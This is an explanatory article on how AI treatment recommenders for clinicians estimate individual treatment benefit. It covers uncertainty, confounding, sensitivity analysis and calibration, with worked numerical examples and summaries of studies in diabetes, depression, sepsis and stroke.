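# Uncertainty and explanation in AI treatment recommenders for clinicians

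## What a treatment recommender does and why its advice is hard to check

A treatment recommender is software that suggests a drug, dose or plan of care for a particular patient to help a clinician decide on treatment. A family doctor might use one to choose a second drug for type 2 diabetes, and an intensive care doctor might use one to set fluids for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most learn from the records of past patients or from clinical trials. Others are large language models that write advice in prose. Developers often include a statement of how uncertain the suggestion is, or an explanation of which facts about the patient led to it, hoping this will help the clinician tell good advice from bad. It is hard to establish whether this works, partly because nobody can look up afterwards which treatment would have been best.

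### Diagnosis, prediction and recommendation

Diagnostic software identifies the condition a patient has now. Prediction software estimates how likely some later event is, usually a bad one. A recommender has to compare what would happen to the patient under different treatments. The three are easy to confuse because they use much the same data and often the same algorithms. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, illustrate the difference with diabetes. A risk score can identify people who are likely to develop the disease, but a doctor considering an antidiabetic drug needs to know how much the drug would change that risk.

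Suppose a patient could take drug A or drug B. Clinicians gave A to half of the earlier patients like this one and B to the other half, effectively at random, and 17% of all these patients had a bad outcome. A good prediction model will output 17%. That prediction would be accurate if the risk were 20% on A and 14% on B, 14% on A and 20% on B, or 17% on both, so it doesn't show which drug, if either, lowers the risk.

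A recommender has to supply a separate figure for each drug. If its estimates for this example patient are 20% on drug A and 14% on drug B, the apparent benefit of B is 6 percentage points.

In *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues say that an ordinary prediction model estimates risk "under current care". This is the risk if clinicians keep treating such patients as they did when the data were collected. Low estimates can be as misleading as high ones. Developers of one pneumonia model hoped to treat low-risk patients at home. The model assigned low risk to people with asthma, because hospitals had often given them intensive care and they had done well. Sending them home would have removed the care that produced those results. The same confusion is common in published research. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 prognostic studies of ECMO, a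 heart-lung machine for the critically ill. All 58 studies included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to support the decision to start it.

An accurate prediction can still lead a clinician to withhold a treatment that would help. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from the tumour's growth rate. Faster growth means shorter survival, so a clinician might decide that radiotherapy is not worthwhile for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours are more susceptible to radiation, so those patients would have benefited most from the treatment. Without it they die sooner, as predicted, and anyone who checks the model after its introduction will still find it accurate.

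### Potential outcomes and confounding

Statisticians set out the comparison in terms of potential outcomes. A potential outcome is what would happen to a patient under a given treatment, whether or not the patient receives it. Write Y(A) = 1 if the patient would have the bad outcome on drug A and Y(A) = 0 if not, and define Y(B) in the same way. The treatment effect for this one person is Y(B) − Y(A). It can only be −1 (B prevents the bad outcome), 0 (the choice makes no difference) or +1 (B causes it). What a recommender estimates is the average of this difference over patients who share the same recorded characteristics x:

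τ(x) = P(Y(B) = 1 | x) − P(Y(A) = 1 | x)

For the example patient this is 0.14 − 0.20 = −0.06.

Once the patient takes one of the drugs, nobody can ever observe the outcome on the other. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986, and *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (2022) explains that nobody can turn back time to undo a treatment. Among 100 patients like the example patient, the estimates imply 20 bad outcomes if everyone takes A and 14 if everyone takes B. B might prevent six bad outcomes and cause none, or it might prevent all 20 and cause 14 in other patients. Both patterns give the same average difference of 6 percentage points, and even a flawless trial in which each participant takes one drug cannot distinguish between them.

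The averages can also be distorted, because they come from some patients who took A and others who took B. This distortion, called confounding, arises when the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues found a clear example in PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that its developers built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the figure to 8%. This is probably because doctors had prescribed the medication to people with earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which also raise the risk and which the model leaves out. The lower figure is therefore not a reason for her to stop taking it.

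If the data include every characteristic that influenced both the choice of drug and the outcome, researchers can replace the invisible quantities with visible ones:

τ(x) = P(Y = 1 | took B, x) − P(Y = 1 | took A, x)

This step also requires overlap, meaning that similar patients have received each treatment, and assumes that treating one patient does not alter another's outcome. Researchers can rarely verify that they have recorded every confounder. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that missing one can even give the estimated effect the wrong sign. If clinicians tended to give drug A to frailer people and nobody recorded frailty, some or all of the 6 points could be due to frailty rather than the drug. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance assigns the drug, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that single trials are generally too small to cover many patient characteristics.

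### Checking advice without an answer key

Clinicians can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy or, failing that, experts' labels of the scan, but they seldom have such a reference for treatment advice. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, point out that the best decision is often hard to identify because evidence is lacking or experts disagree. One patient's outcome does not settle whether the advice was right either. If the example patient takes B and does badly, the advice may still have been right, since 14 in 100 such patients do badly on B. Nor does a good outcome after a clinician overrules the advice and prescribes A show that the advice was wrong, because 80 in 100 do well on A.

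Researchers therefore check recommenders on groups of patients. Dennis, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing*, built a model that predicts blood sugar on each of five classes of diabetes drug. They paired patients who had happened to start the class the model ranked best with similar patients who had started another class. In 12,373 pairs from regions of England not used to build the model, the predicted and observed advantages in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, were both 5.3 mmol/mol. The researchers treat 3 mmol/mol as the smallest difference that matters clinically. Patients could be matched only on recorded characteristics, so unrecorded differences between them could still have biased the comparison.

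Dennis and colleagues partly got around this problem with TriMaster, a crossover trial in which each participant took three of the drug classes in random order. This let them compare drugs within the same person, and they found a mean benefit of 1.9, against a predicted 2.3. The design suits blood sugar, which changes again within months of a switch, but it cannot be used when the outcome is death.

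Predicted treatment effects sometimes fail when checked against outcomes in groups of patients. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, applied 17 methods to two trials of aspirin after stroke, each with around 20,000 patients. Among the patients used for training, those predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse on it, and those predicted to benefit did better. This pattern disappeared in held-out patients from the same trial, and none of the methods validated reliably. For most methods, the spread of predicted effects looked alike in both sets of patients, so the failure could not have been detected from the predictions alone. The methods may have failed because aspirin's effect varies little from one stroke patient to the next.

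Other researchers fall back on expert opinion. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), panelists rated the quality of the possible treatments for each case. If their ratings differed by more than three points, they discussed them and agreed on a score. Otherwise, the median rating was used. These scores measure agreement with the panel, which may or may not correspond to benefit to the patient.

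### Four kinds of recommender

Systems that estimate treatment effects come closest to the definitions above. Developers may fit a separate outcome model for each drug, or a single model with the drug as one of its inputs, and then compare the patient's predicted outcomes on each drug. The diabetes model of Dennis and colleagues is a single regression on 100,107 drug starts. It allows the influence of nine routine characteristics, including age, sex, weight and kidney function, to differ between drugs. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) describes a simpler method, which combines a predicted risk with an effect taken from trials. If the example patient's risk on A is 20% and trials show that B multiplies risk by 0.7, the risk on B is 14%. The choice of method can change the advice. *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based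 approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity* reports results from two models for the same 18,741 diabetes patients and the same pair of drug classes. One model favoured an SGLT2 inhibitor for 87% of them and the other for 99.7%, so at least one patient in eight would get opposite advice.

Some treatment is a series of decisions. An intensive care team, for example, may adjust fluids every few hours, and each dose changes the patient's state at the next decision. Policy-learning systems search past records for a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state, with the best expected result at the end of the sequence, such as survival. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis. More potential outcomes are missing than with a single decision, because every alternative dose would have led to a different sequence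 of later states.

An imitation system learns what clinicians usually did for similar patients and suggests the same. One interface in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) comes close to this. It showed which treatment similar patients had most often received and whether past clinicians had been consistent. Developers can score imitation easily by comparing the suggestion with the prescription on file, but this only measures agreement with past practice, including its faults. In Dennis and colleagues' English data, only 15.2% of drug starts used the class that their model ranked best for blood sugar, and an imitation system trained on those records would reproduce the other 84.8% as well. Clinicians surely had good reasons for some of those choices, such as cost, side effects or heart disease, which a ranking by blood sugar leaves out.

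Language models give advice as text. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) prompts a model to act as an assistant to a physician during a patient encounter. The prompt asks for a recommendation of one or two sentences, some alternatives, scores from 1 to 5 for risk and aggressiveness, and two or three sentences of reasoning. It does not require the model to estimate an outcome under each option. Evaluators often compare such text with a guideline. The scoring instructions in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) give the top score of 5 only to an answer that is complete and faithful to a recommendation from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. A guideline is a sensible reference, but it is written for a class of patients, and the clinician still has to judge the individual case.

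### How few antidepressant models compare drugs

A working recommender would be welcome in depression care, where clinicians choose antidepressants largely by trial and error and only 42% to 53% of patients respond. For the 2026 systematic review *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, He, Huang and colleagues retrieved 5,370 records and kept 19 studies that had applied machine learning to two or more drug treatments and reported results for each. Nine of the 19 trained separate models for separate treatments. Another nine sorted patients into subtypes or symptom trajectories and then examined how those groups responded. Only one estimated the same patient's probability of remission on each of ten treatments, the kind of comparison a prescriber needs.

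Separate models are a poor basis for ranking drugs because each learns from a different sample, so a gap between two outputs may be noise. He and colleagues also distinguish prognostic features, which predict how a patient will fare on any drug, from predictive features, which predict which drug will do better. Most of the 19 studies did not formally make this distinction, but only predictive features can guide the choice of drug. There is some evidence that such features exist. Models for escitalopram and nortriptyline reached an AUC of 0.77 on their own drug and fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 on the other. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who recovers above one who does not, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But a model trained on sertraline did better than chance for escitalopram, a drug of the same class.

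Benrimoh and colleagues trained the ten-treatment model on pooled trials with 9,042 participants, and it reached an AUC of 0.65. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, and a model could reach 0.65 using only prognostic features, which predict outcomes regardless of treatment. In a simulation, following the model's advice instead of assigning drugs at random raised remission by 10 to 11 percentage points, to 54%, but no trial has confirmed this gain. Of the 19 studies, only this one reported calibrated probabilities, meaning probabilities that match observed frequencies.

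The total of 5,370 includes duplicates and studies on other questions, so "one in 5,370" would be an unfair summary. The count is also incomplete. *Development of a differential treatment selection model for depression* presents a neural network that compares six drugs using data from 5,032 people, and it is not among the 19. Even two or three such models would be very few for a decision this common.

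### Why clinicians get uncertainty and explanations

A clinician has to judge a recommendation before the outcome is known, and even the outcome will not show whether the recommendation was right. People judge such advice poorly without help. Sivaraman and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI advice regardless of its quality, while novices relied too much on wrong advice. Statements of uncertainty and explanations are both meant to encourage appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

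For the example patient, the recommender might state its uncertainty as a range around the 6-point benefit. A range from 5 to 7 supports drug B, but with a range from a 15-point benefit to a 3-point harm, the patient's dislike of the drug's side effects could reasonably affect the choice. An explanation might name kidney function as the main reason for preferring B. A clinician who knows that the blood test was done during a passing illness would then have reason to repeat it before prescribing.

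## The sources of uncertainty about one patient's benefit

A range around the example patient's 6-point benefit reflects only the sources of uncertainty that the developers included in the calculation. A narrow range, such as 5 to 7 points, could mean that they had plenty of similar patients on both drugs, or that they left something out. The estimate can mislead because outcomes depend partly on chance, the model may be wrong, few similar patients took one of the drugs, there is hidden confounding, or people disagree about which outcome matters. More records help with only some of these problems.

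### Chance in the outcome

Even if the recommender's figures are exactly right, nobody can tell in advance whether this patient will be among the 14 in every 100 similar patients who do badly on drug B. This is outcome uncertainty, which machine-learning researchers call aleatoric uncertainty.

Adding more patients to the data doesn't reduce this uncertainty. A million more records would make the 14% estimate more precise, but the risk would still be 14%. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification models, points out that learning more about each patient can help. If a new blood test split these patients into two equal groups with risks of 4% and 24% on B, the average would stay at 14%, but each patient would have a more useful estimate.

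Six fewer bad outcomes per 100 patients is a good reason to choose drug B, even though most patients would do well on either drug. Uncertainty about one patient's outcome doesn't weaken that reason.

### How models produce an estimate and a spread

Model uncertainty is doubt about the model itself, because data are few or unlike the patient. The literature calls it epistemic. To measure it, developers usually produce many plausible versions of a model and see how far their answers differ. Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, separate it from outcome uncertainty with a standard identity:

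variance of Y(B) − Y(A) = average variance of the outcomes within each version + variance of the estimated effect between versions

The first term is outcome uncertainty and the second is model uncertainty. Methods for estimating treatment effects normally report only model uncertainty, and they differ in how they generate the versions of the model.

The simplest method fits a separate outcome model for each drug and subtracts one predicted risk from the other. To get a spread, the developer can repeatedly draw a new random sample of patients from the records, refit both models and subtract again. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with a single model that has the drug as one of its inputs. The single model can be steadier because its two predictions share the same noise, but it may give the drug too little weight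 among the other inputs, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Separate models avoid that problem but can't pool what the two groups of patients have in common, which matters most when one group is much smaller.

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) predict risk by adding up many small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 65, and contributes a small amount to the total. The algorithm, described in *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020), starts from an assumption that favours shallow trees, which guards against fitting noise. It then revises the trees one at a time, fitting each to whatever the others have left unexplained. Each pass through all the trees gives one complete model, called a draw, and the algorithm makes many passes.

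Every draw gives the example patient a risk on A and a risk on B. *Incorporating External Data into the Analysis of Clinical Trials* (2021) subtracts the two within each draw, and the spread of the differences gives the patient's interval. *Precision Mental Health* (2025), which estimates the effects of depression treatment, adds the variances of the two predicted outcomes. That sum does not account for any tendency of the two predictions to rise and fall together, so it can make the interval too wide.

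*Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (Hahn, Murray and Carvalho, 2017) reports that BART often beat its competitors in simulations and was never much worse. BART can still be biased when recorded characteristics strongly influence who gets which drug. The paper's own version, the Bayesian causal forest, gives the model an estimate of each patient's chance of receiving the treatment. *Discussion on "Bayesian Regression Tree Models for Causal Inference"* (2021) describes this version as less biased and, in many settings, as producing shorter intervals that contain the true effect more consistently.

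A causal forest also grows many trees but, despite the similar name, isn't Bayesian. Each tree divides patients where the treatment effect, rather than the risk, changes most, then compares drugs A and B among the patients in each group. The forest's estimate for the example patient gives most weight to earlier patients who often land in the same group as that patient. Each tree uses a random part of the data, and the variation between trees shows how much the estimate depends on which patients happened to be in the records.

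Developers often train several copies of a neural network on the same records, each from different random starting values. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) uses such an ensemble. A 2020 paper by Jesson and colleagues uses dropout, a substitute that takes less computation. Dropout trains one network and switches off random parts of it for each prediction.

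Suppose five networks estimate the example patient's benefit at 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3 points. The mean is 6, and the squared differences from the mean average 4, so the standard deviation is 2. Two standard deviations either side of the mean give a range of 2 to 10 points. All five estimates favour B, and more records of similar patients would normally bring them closer together.

This spread does not include uncertainty from the choice of method. The two diabetes models gave opposite advice for at least one patient in eight, though each might have shown little uncertainty on its own.

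### Too few similar patients on one drug

Poor overlap makes the estimated benefit less precise. Suppose the records hold 1,000 patients like the example patient, 500 on each drug. The standard error of the 6-point benefit, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is about 2.4 points. If 950 patients took A and only 50 took B, the standard error rises to 5.1 points, and if only 10 took B, it rises to 11 points.

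More records reduce this uncertainty, but slowly. When 5% of patients receive B, about 4,600 records are needed to match the precision of 1,000 evenly divided ones. If clinicians never give B to such patients, more records from the same clinics will not help. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) proves more generally that the variance of a widely used type of estimator grows without limit as overlap shrinks to zero.

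Researchers often deal with poor overlap by trimming. They estimate each patient's propensity score, the probability of receiving a given treatment, and discard patients whose scores are close to 0 or 1. In a recommender, those patients would get no advice. Jesson and colleagues (2020) argue that trimming can discard the wrong patients, because a low propensity doesn't always mean that data are scarce.

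They showed this with images of handwritten digits, to which they attached invented treatments and outcomes. Nines made up half the data, and one in nine of them received the treatment. Twos always received it, so the data held no information about untreated twos. Each of the other digits received the treatment half the time, but was so much rarer that there were about twice as many treated nines as treated examples of any one of them. A reasonable propensity cut-off would rightly discard the twos, but would also start discarding nines, for which the model had the best information. Withholding advice where model uncertainty was high led to fewer wrong recommendations than withholding it based on the propensity score.

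The same team also used data from a programme for infants, with simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. They removed the children of unmarried mothers from the training data, tested the models on all children, and withheld half of the recommendations. With two separate neural networks, the typical error in the remaining effect estimates was 2.3 whether they withheld advice at random or by propensity score, and 1.3 when they used model uncertainty. With BART, the three figures were 2.6, 2.7 and 1.8. The results are encouraging, but the researchers assumed no hidden confounding.

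Models can agree closely even when the data are inadequate. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case that is easy to restate in terms of drugs. Suppose every record comes from a patient on drug A, and drug B either always works or never does, with equal probability. The best prediction for B is 50%, and every well-trained network will learn to give it. The networks agree perfectly, yet none contains any information about B. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a slightly noisier version of this problem, their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368. Such an ensemble would also pass a calibration check.

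That collapse applies to networks trained across many simulated datasets. For networks fitted closely to a single dataset, Young proves, in a simplified linear case, that disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting values, which the developer chooses. Wide disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but clinicians can take little reassurance from narrow disagreement. It would be sensible to also report how many similar patients took each drug.

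Some other statistical methods for handling poor overlap change which patients the estimate describes. One gives most weight to patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) defends this by arguing that these may be the patients for whom clinical consensus is unclear and research is most needed. But the resulting estimate provides little information about a patient whom clinicians almost always treat with A.

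*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) keeps the original population and calculates the range of average effects that the data allow. If the example patient's risk on A is 20% and nobody similar has taken B, the risk on B could be anything from 0% to 100%. B could therefore lower the patient's risk by up to 20 percentage points or raise it by up to 80, a range too wide to guide prescribing.

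### Hidden confounding

The five networks that estimated a benefit of about 6 points could all be wrong in the same way. This could happen if frailty adds 15 points of risk on either drug, nobody recorded it, and 40% of the patients on drug A were frail, compared with 20% of those on drug B.

| Patients | Risk on A | Risk on B | Benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 29% | 26% | 3 points |
| Not frail | 14% | 11% | 3 points |
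| All, as the records show them | 20% | 14% | 6 points |

Drug B lowers the risk by 3 points whether or not the patient is frail. The other 3 points arise because more of the patients on A were frail: 15 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 3. Every network learned from the same records, so every estimate includes this error. Without it, the five estimates would be 6, 4, 3, 2 and 0, with a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation of 2. The error therefore can't be detected from the spread. More records from the same clinics would bring the estimates closer to 6 than to the correct value of 3.

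Gutman and colleagues call this causal uncertainty and distinguish it from statistical uncertainty, which includes sampling error and noise. Causal uncertainty doesn't shrink as the sample grows, but it may shrink if researchers measure a confounder they had missed. Here they would have to record frailty or run a randomised trial.

### How strong the confounding would have to be

Often neither is possible, but developers can then use sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong any hidden confounding would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) traces the approach to 1959. In the example, if frailty adds 15 percentage points to the risk, its prevalence would have to be more than 40 percentage points higher among patients on A to reverse the advice. If the gap in prevalence stays at 20 percentage points, frailty would have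 to add more than 30 percentage points to the risk. A clinician who knows how colleagues prescribe can judge whether either scenario is plausible.

This calculation needs a named suspect. The marginal sensitivity model, which Jesson and colleagues use in their 2021 paper, doesn't. It considers patients with the same recorded characteristics x and limits how far their odds of receiving a drug can depend on how they would fare on it:

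1/Γ ≤ (odds of receiving the drug, given x and the potential outcome) ÷ (odds given x alone) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If it is 2, patients who would do badly on a drug could have had anywhere from half to twice the usual odds of receiving it.

Suppose the two drugs are equally good, and 17 of 100 patients like the example patient would do badly on either. Clinicians gave each drug to 50 of the 100. To produce the recorded risks of 20% and 14%, they must have given A to 10 of the 17 and B to the other 7. The odds of receiving A were therefore 10 to 7 among patients who would do badly, compared with 1 to 1 overall. A Γ of about 1.43 is enough to account for the entire benefit. The frailty example, which removes half the benefit, corresponds to a Γ of about 1.2.

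The software finds the lowest and highest treatment effects that fit the records for a given Γ, then raises Γ until the range includes zero. *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) reports the largest Γ at which the range still excludes zero. A recommendation with a higher threshold can withstand more unmeasured confounding.

The analysis can't measure how much confounding there is, so somebody has to decide which values of Γ are plausible. In a simulation, Jesson and colleagues recommended treatment only when the whole range favoured it. When they assumed a Γ of about 1.6 and the true value was 4.5, the rule had an error of 3.99. Assuming 4.5 when the true value was 1.6 gave an error of only 0.38, and a correct assumption gave about 0.1. Underestimating confounding therefore produced about ten times as much error as overestimating it. But the rule left people untreated when the range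 was inconclusive, which would do more harm where an untreated patient is in danger.

Newer methods express the assumption differently or extend it to other kinds of data. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) limits the share of patients affected by confounding, but not the strength of confounding among them. This might suit a hospital where one team prescribed by its own unwritten rule. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) extends patient-level bounds to survival times in registries and health records, where some patients leave before the outcome is known. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) uses a framework that includes several common sensitivity models as special cases.

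Sensitivity analysis has the opposite weakness to an ensemble, because its bounds for a chosen Γ can look precise where there are hardly any data. In the 2021 paper, Jesson and colleagues therefore widened their bounds by the spread between networks. They tested the combination on the infant data after hiding one confounder from the models. Withholding the least certain recommendations lowered the error rate more when they measured uncertainty by the combined range than when they used either kind of uncertainty alone.

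### Disagreement about which outcome matters

A patient's benefit also depends on which outcomes count as bad, and people may disagree about that. Gutman and colleagues study patients with acute heart failure whose kidneys are injured during the hospital stay. Doctors must decide how much diuretic to give these patients, and whether to prioritize relieving congestion over maintaining blood flow to the organs. Two recommenders with perfect estimates could suggest different doses if one measured benefit by congestion and the other by kidney function.

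For the example patient, suppose B also causes lasting nausea in 12 more patients per 100 than A does. Per 100 patients, choosing B then means 6 fewer bad outcomes and 12 more cases of nausea. A patient should prefer B if they consider the bad outcome more than twice as bad as the nausea, and A if they consider it less than twice as bad. More records would make both estimates more precise, but the clinician would still have to ask the patient how bad the outcome would be for them compared with the nausea.

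*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes a related category, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether an analysis has the right variables, categories and type of model. A recommender that ignores nausea has this problem. Adding nausea to the model would fix the omission, but two patients given the same complete figures could still reasonably choose different drugs.

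### Where the aleatoric and epistemic labels fall short

Many researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic, but Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, uses three for medical AI. Fan adapts them from a classification by Han and colleagues, which names three sources of medical uncertainty: incomplete knowledge, randomness, and ambiguity, which arises when information conflicts or is hard to interpret. Fan matches randomness to noise in the data and incomplete knowledge to model uncertainty, but replaces ambiguity with distributional uncertainty, which concerns patients unlike those in the training data.

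| Source of uncertainty | Would more of the same records reduce it? | What else could help | Place in Fan's mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outcome | No | Measuring more about each patient | Aleatoric |
| Doubt about the model | Yes | Data from similar patients elsewhere | Epistemic |
| Poor overlap | Slowly, or not at all if nobody received one treatment | Records from clinics that use it, or a trial | Distributional, in part |
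| Hidden confounding | No | Recording the confounder, or a trial | None |
| Which outcome matters | No | Asking the patient | None |

A check for unusual patients catches only some cases of poor overlap. It would pass someone whose age, weight and blood tests are all typical, even if no such person had ever taken treatment B. Jesson and colleagues (2020) avoid this by checking the patient and the treatment together.

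Hidden confounding is harder to classify. Ordinary models may count part of it as chance. For example, if frailty isn't recorded, frail patients' worse outcomes can look random, even though a clinician could have assessed frailty at the bedside. In the 2021 paper, Jesson and colleagues explain that without further assumptions, it is generally impossible to tell how much of this unexplained variation comes from confounding.

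The definitions behind the two-way division also conflict. *Position* (2025), a critique focused on language-model agents, describes a case where only two models remain plausible and they give opposite, fully confident answers. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many models remain plausible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also finds the division contradictory and proposes a replacement.

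Young suggests a more practical repair, dividing epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would remove and the part that only different data would remove. Hidden confounding and a complete lack of overlap belong in the second part. Disagreement about outcomes still fits in neither part, because it isn't a gap in the data.

Fan wants clinicians to be able to trace uncertainty to its origin, and systems to suggest a further test or a review when needed. Those are good aims, but they require a more specific label than "epistemic". If the example patient's benefit is uncertain because nobody recorded frailty, the clinician can assess frailty today, but another test won't help if the uncertainty is there because nobody like this patient has ever taken B.

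## What a stated probability or interval promises

Like the advice itself, a stated probability can be checked only on groups of patients, in this case those who received the same figure. One patient's blood pressure can't show whether a 90% interval was accurate, so researchers have to check the share of patients whose readings fall inside their intervals. A clinician therefore needs to know which group a probability or interval describes.

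### Calibration of risks

A model is calibrated if the bad outcome occurs in a share p of the patients to whom it assigns a risk of p:

P(Y = 1 | predicted risk = p) = p, for every p

Suppose a model has made these predictions for 1,000 patients on drug A:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Bad outcomes | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 30% | 200 | 52 | 26% |

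The model predicts 180 bad outcomes (40 + 80 + 60), and 180 occurred, so it is right on average, which statisticians call calibration in the large. But the low predictions are too low and the high ones too high, which is typical of a model that has fitted noise in its training data. Moderate calibration, the version in the formula, requires every row to match. *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* (Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues, 2026) also describes a strong version, which requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, and cites the view that this is neither achievable nor strictly desirable.

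A calibrated model can still be useless. A model that assigned 18% to every patient in the table would be perfectly calibrated, but a clinician couldn't use it to tell one patient from another. The definition of calibration applies to any stated probability, including the confidence a language model attaches to its advice.

### How correct risks can give the wrong benefit

Suppose developers fit a separate model for each drug. The model for drug B takes smoking into account and the model for drug A doesn't. Half of the patients smoke.

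| Patients | Predicted risk on A | True risk on A | Predicted risk on B | True risk on B | Predicted benefit of B | True benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 26% | 17% | 17% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Non-smokers | 20% | 14% | 11% | 11% | 9 points | 3 points |

Everyone has a predicted risk of 20% on A, and 20% of them would do badly on it, since 26% and 14% average to 20%. The predictions for B are exactly right in both groups. Both models are therefore calibrated at every risk they predict, not just on average. The average benefit of 6 points is also right. Yet the predicted benefit is larger for non-smokers, who actually benefit less, so a clinician who reserved B for patients with a large predicted benefit would give it to the non-smokers.

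*Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* (Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in real patients. It uses a trial that randomly assigned 1,032 people who were still depressed after three weeks on sertraline either to switch to mirtazapine or to add it to the sertraline. Recovery rates were 31% and 36%, respectively. Logistic regression and gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, predicted recovery about equally well, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.76, and their average predictions were very close to the true rates in both arms. But with the logistic regression, groups with larger predicted benefits tended to have smaller observed benefits.

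Patients whose treatment agreed with the logistic regression recovered only 2.1 percentage points more often than those whose treatment went against it. The recovery rate was 4.7 points higher with adding mirtazapine for everyone than with switching everyone. Gradient boosting did better than the logistic regression, but following it gained only 0.5 points over adding mirtazapine for everyone, with an interval from −3.0 to 3.9.

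Benefit is easy to get wrong because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the example patient's true risks are 19% on A and 15% on B, the predictions of 20% and 14% are each off by only one point, but the true benefit is 4 points, not the predicted 6. Errors can also cancel, as Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out. If both predictions are 3 points too high, the predicted benefit is still right.

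### Checking the benefit in trial data

Calibration for benefit means that patients with a predicted benefit of b really do gain b on average. In a randomised trial, researchers can write this in terms of outcomes they observe:

P(Y = 1 | took A, predicted benefit = b) − P(Y = 1 | took B, predicted benefit = b) = b

They usually check it by grouping patients:

1. Predict each participant's benefit using a model that has not seen that participant's outcome.
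2. Sort the participants by predicted benefit and divide them into, say, five groups.
3. In each group, subtract the observed risk on B from the observed risk on A.
4. Compare the result with the group's average predicted benefit.

The comparison within each group is still randomised, because the prediction uses only what was known before treatment. A line through the five points should have a slope of 1. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) interprets a slope below 1 as overfitting, meaning the model exaggerates how much patients differ in benefit. A negative slope, as in the depression trial, means the groups predicted to benefit more tended to benefit less.

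Even a model of the right form can fail this check. Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices*, simulated a trial of 2,000 people and fitted a model from the same family that had generated the data. Predicted survival agreed well with observed survival in both arms, but the slope for benefit was 0.63, with an interval from 0.20 to 1.06. Following the model's advice led to no better survival at two years than treating everyone.

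The width of that interval shows how much data the check requires. In a trial of 1,000 patients like the example patient, each of the five groups would have about 100 people on each drug, and the standard error of its observed benefit would be about 5.3 points, nearly as large as the benefit itself. In simulations by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, their tests worked well with 10,000 patients and found pronounced errors with 2,500, but had limited power with 500. A small trial that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that the predicted benefits are right.

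Their own method avoids choosing groups. It sorts patients by predicted benefit and keeps a running total of the prediction errors, which should stay near zero if the model is calibrated. They tested it on GUSTO-I, a trial that compared two clot-dissolving drugs, TPA and streptokinase, after a heart attack. They trained one model on 13,342 patients outside the United States and another on a random tenth of those patients. In 17,168 American patients, the first model showed no clear miscalibration, and its running total stayed within 0.7 percentage points of zero. The second model's total was as far as 3.3 points from zero. This model overestimated the benefit of TPA for patients with high predictions and underestimated it for those with low ones.

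The second model was trained on a small sample in which, by chance, deaths were 1.7 percentage points higher with TPA. Among the American patients, TPA lowered deaths by 1.2 points. Such errors can lead to harmful advice. In simulations for *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021), models trained on small and even medium samples predicted that treatment would harm some patients when it harmed nobody.

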